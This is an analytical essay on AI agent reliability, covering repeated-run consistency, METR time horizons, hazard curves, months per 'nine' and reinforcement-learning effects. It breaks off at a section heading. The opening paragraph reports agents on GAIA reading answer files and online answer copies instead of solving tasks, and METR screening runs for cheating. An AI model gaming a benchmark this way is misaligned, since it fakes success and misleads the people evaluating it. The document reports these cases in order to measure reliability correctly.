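GAIA had a different problem: agents could find the answers. An agent's working folder contained a file with the correct answer, and file paths revealed the benchmark's name. In many cases, agents went straight to an online copy of the answers. The Princeton team closed these routes and fixed a missing-software problem that had made agents fail every task involving an Excel spreadsheet. Both faults can inflate consistency, because an agent succeeds every time if it looks up the answer and fails every time if it can't open the file.

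### Computer use and longer tasks

The gap between occasional and repeated success is also large when agents operate ordinary programs through the screen. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-5 agent on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop and web tasks. The agent solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts but only about 36% all ten times, so it was inconsistent on about 42%.

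They also ran three models three times each, and then repeated the test with instructions that spelled out what would count as success.

| Model | One run succeeds | All three succeed | All three, if every task were equally hard | All three, with clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 35% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13% | 38.2% |

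The fourth column is the single-run rate cubed. All three models did much better than that, so they were closer to the agent that always solves the same tasks. When Claude solved a task once, it had an 87% chance of solving it on both of the other runs.

The gains from clearer instructions suggest that some of the inconsistency came from ambiguity in the requests. If an instruction has two reasonable readings and the grader accepts only one, an agent that alternates between them will seem unreliable. The researchers wrote the clearer versions with help from the grading program, which a real user wouldn't have, but a user can still describe the desired result more precisely.

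Randomness in the model explained only part of the inconsistency. Removing it from three smaller models raised the share of tasks solved three times in a row from 12.5% to 18.0% for one and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. Cosmetic changes to the computer's environment lowered Claude's rate from 61.2% to 55.7%.

Khanal and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on longer work. They used 396 tasks in four bands of length and ran each task three times. Average success per run fell from 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 52.1% on those that take two hours or more. GLM-4.5 Air was the best model on the shortest tasks, at 94.9%, but fell to 66.7% on the longest. Three other models stayed at about 80% or higher.

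Task length mattered much more in some kinds of work than in others. On a scale that gives credit for partly finished tasks, coding scores fell from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest groups of tasks, while document processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes take an agent only four to eight actions.

Khanal and colleagues also report that the strongest models' success varied more across long tasks than across short ones, and they treat this as a sign of capability. A simpler explanation is that the models succeeded less often on long tasks. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so it grows as success falls from near 100% toward 50%. MiniMax M2.5 succeeded 93.9% of the time on the two shorter bands and 83.2% on the two longer ones. That drop alone would multiply the variance by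 2.4, and the measured ratio was 2.6, so the ratio adds little information beyond the average success rates.

### Would enough accuracy make consistency moot?

The Princeton metrics deliberately exclude much of the benefit of higher accuracy, but a company that uses an agent still gets that benefit. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the chance that two runs both succeed rose by about 21 percentage points. About 17 of those points came from higher average success and 4 from fewer cases where one run succeeded and the other failed. The finding that reliability barely improved sets accuracy aside, so it would be misleading as a description of how much more dependable the agents became for their users.

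Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their way of separating reliability from capability is one of several, but they defend the separation because accuracy alone doesn't show how predictable an agent's failures are.

A related objection is that a sufficiently capable model will be reliable automatically, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. The researchers reply that this is true only when success is perfect, and that current models are far from that on realistic tests. They add that benchmark designers will keep producing harder tests as models improve.

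But the objection starts to matter well before the limit. If an agent's average success rate is *a*, two independent runs of the same task can end differently at most 2a(1 − a) of the time. That is 32% at 80% success, 18% at 90% and 2% at 99%. Harder benchmarks don't change this for a company whose work stays the same, such as an airline handling refund requests. At the three to five nines that Rabanser and colleagues want for high-stakes work, almost no inconsistency would be left to measure, although the few remaining failures could still be hard to predict.

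Their reply is stronger for the agents they tested, none of which averaged more than 80%. At that level, consistency still greatly affects how an employer can use an agent.

They concede that the two benchmarks cover a narrow range of real work. They also used only one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and runs its loop) per benchmark, and a different scaffold could change the results substantially. They plan to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which would be more informative about the coding agents people use. Setting the temperature to zero may also have made some agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that maximize their accuracy.

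Another objection is that consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool shouldn't give the same ideas every time. The researchers agree and suggest that users drop or reweight any measure that doesn't suit their purpose.

### Is there a rate of nines per year?

None of these studies gives a usable estimate of how quickly agents are gaining nines of reliability. Outcome consistency can't be converted into nines, because an agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score. The computer-use study and the study of longer tasks both compare models but don't follow them over time.

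The best available estimate of the rate of improvement, though a rough one, comes from the average success of Google's two Pro models in the Princeton data. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed 37.8% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, released 11 months later, failed 20.9% of the time. Reliability therefore rose from 0.42 to 0.68 nines per task, or one nine every 42 months. The pace is one nine every 36 months on GAIA alone and one every 55 months on τ-bench.

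The agents' pace of 42 months per nine happens to be close to the 44 months per nine in Waymo's takeover record. But the agents' figure depends on just two Google models, and GPT-5.5, released two months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a lower average success rate. The cleaned τ-bench is also so small that each task is worth almost four percentage points. Neither Google model had reached its first nine, so even a precise estimate of the pace would not show whether the second nine takes as much work as the first.

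## How much shorter must tasks be for higher reliability?

Studies that repeat tasks rarely follow agents for more than a couple of years. METR's time horizons cover models released since 2019, so they better show how fast agents improve. They also suggest that users can get more reliability from the same agent by giving it shorter tasks. An agent that fails half of the jobs that would take a person two days may rarely fail at one that would take ten minutes.

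### How METR fits a horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes people. For most tasks it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For the rest it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks. It then runs an agent six times on every task, looks for runs in which the agent cheated, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

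S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *S(t)* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which *S(t)* is 80%. METR's 50% horizon for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Tasks therefore had to be about five and a half times shorter for GPT-5's success rate to rise from 50% to 80%.

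A horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work alone. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours, because the people it times have never seen the project before. A task also has to be one coherent piece of work, so METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

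The estimates become less precise as horizons get longer. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For its successor, Opus 4.6, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason is that few long tasks have measured human completion times. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The longer tasks in its November update should help, though Kinniment and colleagues say that measurement is getting harder.

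The growth rate of time horizons is easier to estimate than their level. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. More recent models have improved faster. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months, and by early 2026 horizons seemed to be growing about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

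### Three curves through the same data

METR's curve is one of several that fit. In February 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up a simpler one that he had proposed the year before. He had assumed a constant hazard rate, meaning that an agent that has got through the first hour of a task is as likely to fail in the next minute as it was in the first. Success then decays exponentially, with the 50% horizon as its half-life:

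S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon at a success rate *p* is h·log₂(1/p), where h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it.

Gus Hamilton, whose analysis changed Ord's mind, fitted a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical statisticians use when the risk of failure changes over time:

S(t) = exp(−(λt)^k)

The parameter *λ* scales the hazard up or down at every length, and *k* sets how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is constant if *k* is 1 and falls if *k* is below 1, so that an agent that has survived the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail. Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gives Hamilton's range for the best models as 0.6 to 0.9. Ord concedes that a curve with an extra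 parameter will always fit better, but he found it convincing that the estimate was below 1 for every model.

Under the Weibull curve, the horizon at success rate *p* is h·(log₂(1/p))^(1/k). The table applies the curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. For METR's curve, it assumes *β* = 1, which makes the odds of failure proportional to task length.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 1 |
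|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes | 4 hours |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 42 minutes | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 83 seconds | 1 second | 58 seconds |

The curves give similar horizons at 80% reliability but very different ones at 99%. Using Hamilton's own fits, Ord puts the Weibull 99% horizon at a twentieth of the one from the log-logistic curve, the type METR uses. The log-logistic curve fits slightly better, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he found it more plausible to begin with. He doesn't think there is enough data to decide between them, and he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

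METR gives a similar reason for not publishing a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks with fewer errors, including very short tasks, which are harder to design and to time people on. The result would also depend heavily on choices of method.

There is also evidence that smooth curves of this kind don't hold for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for the AI systems barely rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Cutting a half-hour task to three minutes would then do little for reliability. The 14-minute and 10-minute estimates in the table both fall within that range.

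### Months per nine

A user who can't shorten a task can wait for a better agent. How long the wait is depends on the same curves.

When failures are rare, the Weibull failure rate is approximately (λt)^k. Cutting the failure rate tenfold on a task of fixed length therefore requires cutting λ by a factor of 10^(1/k). The 50% horizon is inversely proportional to λ, so it has to grow by the same factor, which takes log₂(10)/k doublings.

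| Curve | Doublings per nine | Months per nine, doubling every 3.6 months | Months per nine, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 3.3 | 12 | 23 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 5.5 | 20 | 39 |

Karpathy's recollection of 20 to 30 months per nine at Tesla falls within this range. His idea of a steady march also fits, since nines arrive at regular intervals as long as the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate. As with Tesla, a steady pace doesn't show how much work each nine takes.

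The wait for higher reliability also depends on the agent's current horizon. Under constant hazard, an agent with a 16-hour horizon fails a one-hour task 4% of the time. To succeed 99% of the time, it needs a 69-hour horizon, which it would reach in under eight months at the faster pace. It would reach 99.9% in about 20 months. With *k* = 0.6, the agent fails 12% of the time and would reach the same two targets in 22 and 42 months. At the slower pace, all these waits nearly double.

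The last of those targets corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 54,000 hours, or 26 years of full-time work. Nobody has data on tasks anywhere near that long, and it is odd that reliability on a one-hour task should depend on them. At most, this shows that under a falling-hazard curve, short-task reliability improves slowly compared with the 50% horizon.

An error in the level of the horizon shifts the date of every nine by the same amount, so the intervals between them don't change. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which is a shift of only about four months at the faster pace and eight months at the slower one.

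A more serious problem is that the calculation holds *k* fixed while *λ* falls. Ord reports that in the years up to early 2026, better models had lower *λ* but much the same *k*. METR likewise expects horizons at higher reliability to follow the trend at 50% and 80%. But the measured 50% and 80% horizons may have started to grow at different rates. The first estimates for Opus 4.6 were 14 hours 30 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%, a ratio of almost 14, compared with 5.5 for GPT-5. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew more than sixfold and the 80% horizon two and a half times.

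A Weibull curve drawn through each model's two points has *k* = 0.67 for GPT-5 and 0.43 for Opus 4.6. Extended to 99%, the curves give a horizon of 14 seconds for GPT-5 and 3 seconds for the newer Opus 4.6. So the 50% horizon could grow very fast while reliability on simple tasks got worse.

Two points are far too few to conclude that this happened. The estimates for the two models came from different versions of the task suite, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method in March, and Cotra's interval for Opus 4.6 spans more than a factor of ten. Ord had also expected a lower, more human *k* for Opus 4.5, which had an outstanding 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% one. Hamilton's estimate was similar to those for other agents, which puzzled him. Still, inferring nines from the growth of the 50% horizon relies on an assumption that may not hold for the newest of these models.

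### Two meanings of 80%

An 80% horizon is based on an average success rate, so it can be the same for an agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and one that has an 80% chance on each. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A user who can tell which tasks belong to the first third doesn't need to shorten them. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of the task length at which four runs in a row all succeed half the time. That length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. It would have been four times shorter if every task of a given length had the same constant hazard.

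This mixture of tasks can make the average hazard fall over time even when the hazard within each task is constant, which weakens the case that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Suppose that every task has a constant hazard, but that half of the tasks have a half-life of one hour for the agent and the other half 16 hours. The average success rate is then 73% on one-hour tasks, 45% on four-hour tasks and 36% on eight-hour tasks. These averages imply a hazard of 32% per hour in the first hour, 16% per hour over the next three, and 6% per hour over the four after that. The hazard falls because the agent tends to fail the hard tasks sooner, leaving mostly easy ones.

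Zhao proves more generally that any log-logistic curve with *β* of 1 or less, or Weibull curve with *k* of 1 or less, could come from a mixture of constant hazards. Hazards that rise within each task could also produce either curve. Hamilton's estimates, however precise, therefore can't show that an agent's risk falls as it works. This doesn't affect the months per nine in the table, which depend only on the average curve keeping its shape.

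Zhao uses repeated runs of the same tasks to separate the two effects in METR's data, since the more often two runs of a task end the same way, the more of the variation must come from differences between tasks. For the best models, the median estimates imply a *k* of about 1.9 on the newer task suite and 2.6 on the older one, so success on a given kind of task would drop faster with length than constant hazard implies. The result is fragile, because with only the tasks that METR timed on people, none of the ten leading models on the newer suite had a *k* clearly above 1.

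If it holds, though, it changes how long it takes to gain a nine. With a *k* of 1.9, and if progress lengthens the time horizon for every kind of task by the same factor, a tenfold cut in failures on one kind of task takes 1.7 doublings, or about six months at the faster pace and twelve at the slower one. Average reliability across all tasks improves more slowly because it includes tasks the agent has almost no chance of completing. An employer who keeps an agent on work that suits it might therefore see reliability improve much faster than one would expect from the horizon curves.

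### Errors that breed errors

If the steps of a task fail independently, one more nine of per-step accuracy makes the feasible task ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) argues that small gains in per-step accuracy can therefore hide large gains in task length. The paper also found that steps aren't independent, because a model becomes more likely to make a mistake when its context contains its own earlier mistakes.

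A longer task can make even the early steps harder, before the model has made any mistakes. Zhao gave the open-weight model Qwen3-8B chains of simple arithmetic, with each step multiplying the previous result by one listed number and adding another. Some chains had 24 steps, and others had the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the request, although they added only 144 tokens (the word fragments that models read).

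The effect reappeared in three more experiments. In one, a second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on its first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps. Both models are small and worked on an artificial task without tools, so the size of the effect won't carry over to commercial agents. But horizon data can't rule out the effect, because METR never runs one task at two lengths.

When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of the chain as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate result, its error rate went back to the level of a short task. This suggests that shortening a task can also make the remaining steps easier, which the horizon formulas don't account for.

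Cutting a job into pieces doesn't by itself make the whole job more reliable. Under constant hazard, an agent with a 16-hour horizon completes 14-minute pieces 99% of the time. A 16-hour job contains 69 such pieces, and the chance that all of them succeed is 50%, the same as for the undivided job. Zhao's restart worked because the experimenter supplied a correct starting value. In practice, someone or something has to catch an error in one piece before the next piece builds on it.

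*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports that hazard accelerates during a task, but its figures only weakly support this. From an average per-step reliability of 0.61, it projects 42% success on eight-step tasks and 24% on hundred-step ones. If every step succeeded independently 61% of the time, an eight-step task would succeed 2% of the time. The projected curve also flattens as tasks get longer, which is the opposite of what accelerating hazard would produce. Averaging over very different agents or tasks would produce a flattening curve, as it does in METR's data.

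### Should people set the standard?

A 99% horizon of 50 seconds is weaker evidence against an AI agent than it seems, because the same formula gives implausibly short horizons for people. With *k* = 0.37, a person with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have a 99% horizon of 0.6 seconds. People do longer jobs than that with 99% reliability, so either the curve fails for short tasks or METR's tasks are a poor guide to how reliably people do their ordinary work.

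One response is to drop the fixed target and ask whether an agent is at least as reliable as a person on tasks of the same length. The table uses Hamilton's values of *k* to compare an agent and a person who both have a 16-hour horizon at 50% reliability.

| Length of task | Agent succeeds | Person succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 88% | 78% |
| 4 hours | 74% | 66% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 64 hours | 20% | 31% |
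| 160 hours | 6% | 20% |

By this standard, the agent is already better at anything shorter than two working days but falls behind on projects that take weeks. The comparison is plausible because Ord reports that Opus 4.5 had about the same *λ* as people. The agent's weakness would then be long projects, where nobody expects 99% reliability from anyone, rather than the short tasks that require the most nines, which are the usual worry.

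The human figures are probably too low, though, because the people METR timed were working on unfamiliar projects and were told to finish as fast as possible. An employee who knows the codebase and can ask a colleague would fail less often, especially on one-hour tasks. Human failures also affect the agents' scores, because METR leaves failed attempts out of its average times. When ErnestScribbler accounted for these failures, the agents' horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

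### Horizons on real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. In its original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, METR found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole rather than relying on automatic tests. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

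Evidence from inside AI companies supports the same conclusion. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses such data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do. His comparison implies 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's trend gives 26.7 hours for the best models available on 1 September. For the same models, he finds that the extrapolated horizon is 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

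A factor of 33 is five doublings, which take 18 months at the faster pace and 35 at the slower one. If the gap stayed constant, the horizon on real work would lag the benchmark by that long, and each nine would take as long as before. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If so, each nine on real work takes longer than any figure calculated from METR's trend.

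Naam compares internal data with an extrapolation from other benchmark scores, not with METR's own measurements of those models. Real assignments may also include tasks that no agent could complete, an objection he addresses in an addendum. If 15% of assignments are impossible or hopelessly vague, an agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which sharply lowers its 80% horizon. Employees probably also assign harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. These effects could explain part of the gap, but for an employer, an impossible or badly described task still counts as a failure, and shortening it won't change that.

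## Can reinforcement learning turn occasional success into reliable success?

Giving an agent shorter tasks makes it more reliable without changing the agent itself. Developers can also change the agent by training it with reinforcement learning on tasks it already completes some of the time.

The usual method needs a verifier, such as an answer key for maths problems or a set of tests for a program. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) reduces many published methods to one loop. The model attempts a task several times, the verifier marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training program adjusts the model to make attempts like the right ones more likely. The loop then repeats with another task.

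A widely used version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) compares each attempt with the others in its group:

A = (r − μ)/σ

Here *r* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, μ is the group's average, σ is its standard deviation, and *A* is the attempt's weight. Suppose a model succeeds in one of twenty attempts. The average is 0.05 and the standard deviation is 0.22, so the success gets a weight of 4.4 and each failure gets −0.23. The program makes every token of the successful attempt more likely and every token of the failures slightly less likely. The next twenty attempts should contain more successes to learn from, and after enough rounds success can become the usual outcome.

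Reinforcement learning needs some successes to start with. At a 5% success rate, a group of twenty attempts has a 64% chance of containing at least one success. At a rate of one in 10,000, the chance is 0.2%. Davis and Recht point out that refining the algorithm doesn't help if nobody can produce a correct answer.

Current agents succeed only some of the time on many tasks, which gives reinforcement learning plenty to work with. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks, running each one 20 times. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once but only 18% every time, so its results were mixed on the other 76%. Claude Opus 5 was the most consistent, solving 48% every time. These are released models, so the inconsistency remained after their developers had finished training them.

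### Why later nines take more training

To see why progress slows, take a single task and let one adjustable number, θ, set the chance of success:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

This is the sigmoid function, which is 50% at θ = 0 and approaches 100% as θ grows. Plain policy-gradient training increases θ at a rate equal to the curve's slope, p(1 − p). That slope falls from 0.25 at 50% success to about 0.01 at 99% and about 0.001 at 99.9%, so each round of training changes the model less as it improves.

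If *q* is the failure rate, 1 − p, and *t* is the amount of training, then

dq/dt = −p²q²

When failures are rare, *p* is close to 1, so this is nearly dq/dt = −q², which gives q ≈ 1/t. A tenfold cut in failures therefore takes ten times as much total training. This is the harsher power law from the earlier comparison of effort, with *a* = 1.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved the same 1/t rate for a choice among any number of actions. They also proved that the plain method can't converge faster than this, even with the exact slope. A bonus for randomness makes training converge much faster, but the policy it converges to still chooses worse actions some of the time.

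GRPO changes the calculation because it divides by the standard deviation, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a large group. Davis and Recht show that this amounts to maximizing a different function of the success rate. They don't derive the speed, but their result implies that θ moves at √(p(1 − p)) and failures fall as 1/t². Reaching each nine then takes about three times as much total training as reaching the one before. They also mention dividing by the variance, p(1 − p), which would make θ move at a constant speed. Failures would then fall exponentially, and each later nine would take about the same amount of additional training, as in Karpathy's rule.

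The table gives the extra training needed for each improvement on one task. In each column, 1 is the training needed to get from 5% to 90%.

| Improvement | Plain policy gradient | Divided by standard deviation | Divided by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 90% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% to 99% | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.47 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 24 | 3.2 | 0.45 |
| 99.9% to 99.99% | 236 | 10 | 0.45 |

The last column makes later nines look easier to reach than they are, because the table assumes that the training program has the exact average over all possible attempts. Real programs estimate it from small groups, and a group in which every attempt succeeds has no failure to learn from. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the chance that all *G* attempts in a group end the same way as p^G + (1 − p)^G. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the average number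 of attempts needed to see both a success and a failure as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1.

| Success rate | Groups of 16 with both outcomes | Attempts needed to see both |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56% | 20 |
| 90% | 81% | 10 |
| 99% | 15% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 1.6% | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 0.16% | 10,000 |

GRPO gives a single failure in a group of 16 a weight of −3.9. That weight stays the same as failures become rarer, but fewer groups contain one. So once failures are much rarer than one per group, the failure rate falls as 1/t again, about four times faster than under the plain method. With groups of this size, the change happens around the first nine.

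*DAPO* (2025) describes a popular remedy: discarding groups where every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, and sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. In the single-task model, each nine then takes about the same number of updates, because every update includes a failure. But each update takes ten times as many attempts as it did one nine earlier. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* notes that papers using this method usually count the updates and leave out the discarded attempts. Whether each nine takes equal work can therefore depend on whether one counts updates or attempts. For agents, whose attempts may last hours, running the attempts is likely to be most of the work.

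*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that when training covers many tasks, discarding also removes those the model almost always or almost never solves, which concentrates training on tasks of middling difficulty. This is sensible for raising the average score, but it does little to raise the success rate on a task from 99% to 99.9%.

As with the earlier power law, nines could still arrive at a steady pace if training budgets grew tenfold between them.

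### Making rare failures easier to learn from

Developers can also look for failures more efficiently. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, started with a small model that solved 82.6% of its 7,500 maths training problems. They ran the model on each problem 128 times and selected the 2,147 it got wrong one to seven times. For each of these problems, they kept the opening of a failed attempt, cut at a point from which the model would recover about half the time. They then trained the model to continue from there.

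Ordinary training on the same 2,147 problems raised the average score on five maths tests only from 40.6% to 40.7%. Training on the failed openings raised it to 44.5%, compared with 44.0% for training on an equal number of new, harder problems. Training on the failed openings also made the model better at recovering from a wrong start, but slightly more likely to abandon a correct one.

This is good evidence that training can stall while a model still has failures to learn from. But the method needs at least one failed attempt per problem, so Kim and colleagues couldn't use it on another 2,455 problems that the model had solved in all 128 attempts. The model also still failed more than half the time on the new problems used to test it, so the experiment didn't measure whether a nearly reliable model became more reliable.

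Learning shared across tasks could help more. The 1/t law describes one task in isolation, but a model uses the same adjustable numbers for every task. Suppose a model fails one in 1,000 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks because it misreads dates. Attempting every task once would produce about ten such failures, which is enough to train on, and learning to read dates correctly could improve performance on all 10,000 tasks. Training would not have this advantage if each failure had a different cause.

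*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains how training for pass@k, the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, can lower the success rate of a single attempt. Such training gives most weight to tasks the model rarely solves, and the adjustments that help with those tasks can make the model worse at others. Pass@k is therefore the wrong objective for an agent that has to be right the first time.

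### New ability or only more consistency?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new tasks or only makes it more consistent on tasks it could already solve. Greater consistency doesn't help with tasks the model can never solve, and these limit its average success rate. If they make up a tenth of an agent's work, its success rate can't exceed 90%, or one nine, however consistent it is on the rest.

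Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions further trained by reinforcement learning on maths, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one maths test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. During one training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

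Changes in the success rates on individual problems explain both results. After training, more problems had success rates near 100% and fewer had rates of 10% or 20%, but more also had a rate of zero. This is mostly an improvement for someone who gets only one attempt, since a one-in-a-hundred chance of solving a problem was of little use to them. But it leaves later training with fewer occasional successes to build on.

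Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that base models often reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. They used another model to judge the reasoning as well as the answer. By that standard, a trained 32-billion-parameter model outperformed its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

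Lucky answers can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They read the reasoning on the hardest solvable problems in one set of school maths questions. The base model solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them it produced at least one sound solution. They found the same pattern in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

Others questioned whether the models had trained long or broadly enough. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's group suggested in its ProRL project that earlier experiments may have stayed within one subject and stopped before the models had explored enough. Liu's group saw new patterns of reasoning after training but acknowledged a loss when it allowed many attempts. Chen and colleagues, also cited by Wen's group, found gains at up to 1,024 attempts, notably on recent programming problems. By contrast, Wu, Xuan and colleagues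 (2025) found in *The Invisible Leash?* that more questions lost all their correct solutions than gained one.

The effect of reinforcement learning may also depend on the training that comes before it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly trained model improved its results with both one attempt and 32. When the model first learned to imitate worked solutions, reinforcement learning still improved its results with one attempt but worsened them with 32.

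For agents, more of the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning adds new ability. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent on 200 questions, then gave it 64 attempts at each of 100 new ones that required two searches, the second depending on the first. The agent solved 81 at least once, compared with 77 for the base model. It gained five questions over the base model and lost one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (November 2026) is more persuasive because its trained agents outperformed the base models at large numbers of attempts, across three training algorithms and several models.

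*KARL* (2026) reports that its trained search agent did better in two attempts than the base model did in sixteen. Greater consistency on tasks the base model could already solve could be enough to produce that result. If training raises the success rate on a task from 2% to 50%, the trained model has a 75% chance of solving it in two attempts, compared with 28% for the base model in sixteen. Similarly, 64 failed attempts don't prove that a model can't solve a task.

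Yue and colleagues had proposed that training with many rounds of action might overcome the limit they found. The later agent studies suggest they were right, although the gains in ability so far look smaller than the gains in consistency. In Zhai's experiment, perfect consistency on all 81 solvable questions would give the agent only 0.7 nines.

### Do agents become more consistent after training?

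Few published experiments compare agents' consistency before and after training. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) ran each maths problem 16 times at several stages of training. As the mechanism predicts, the share of problems solved in most or all of the 16 attempts rose, while problems with no correct attempts remained difficult.

*Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) describes agents that were trained on simulated airline requests and then tested four times on each of 50 separate requests. One training method raised a 30.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 58.0% to 68.0%, but a 4-billion-parameter model's rate rose only from 63.8% to 64.6%.

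After reinforcement learning, Zhai's search agent solved more of the two-search questions within 64 attempts, but its success rate on a single attempt fell from 36.3% to 33.5%. So reinforcement learning doesn't always make an agent more consistent, especially on questions it hasn't practised.

The training process can be inconsistent too. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) repeated one training recipe five times for an agent that operates a screen. The five resulting agents clicked a particular button at rates ranging from 0% to 86%. With that much variation, a true gain of 7.7 points would appear as a loss in 33% to 44% of single runs. Runs varied less in *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), where average scores from three similar runs differed by at most two points, well below the paper's gain of 5.4 points on a test of software repairs.

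An agent's consistency under training conditions may also disappear when conditions change, because it can only practise recovering from faults that its training includes. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) tested agents trained with reinforcement learning while making their tools return server errors. The success rate of one 32-billion-parameter agent fell from 78% to 53%. Small agents trained under deliberately varied conditions still lost about 17 points.

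### Karpathy's straw

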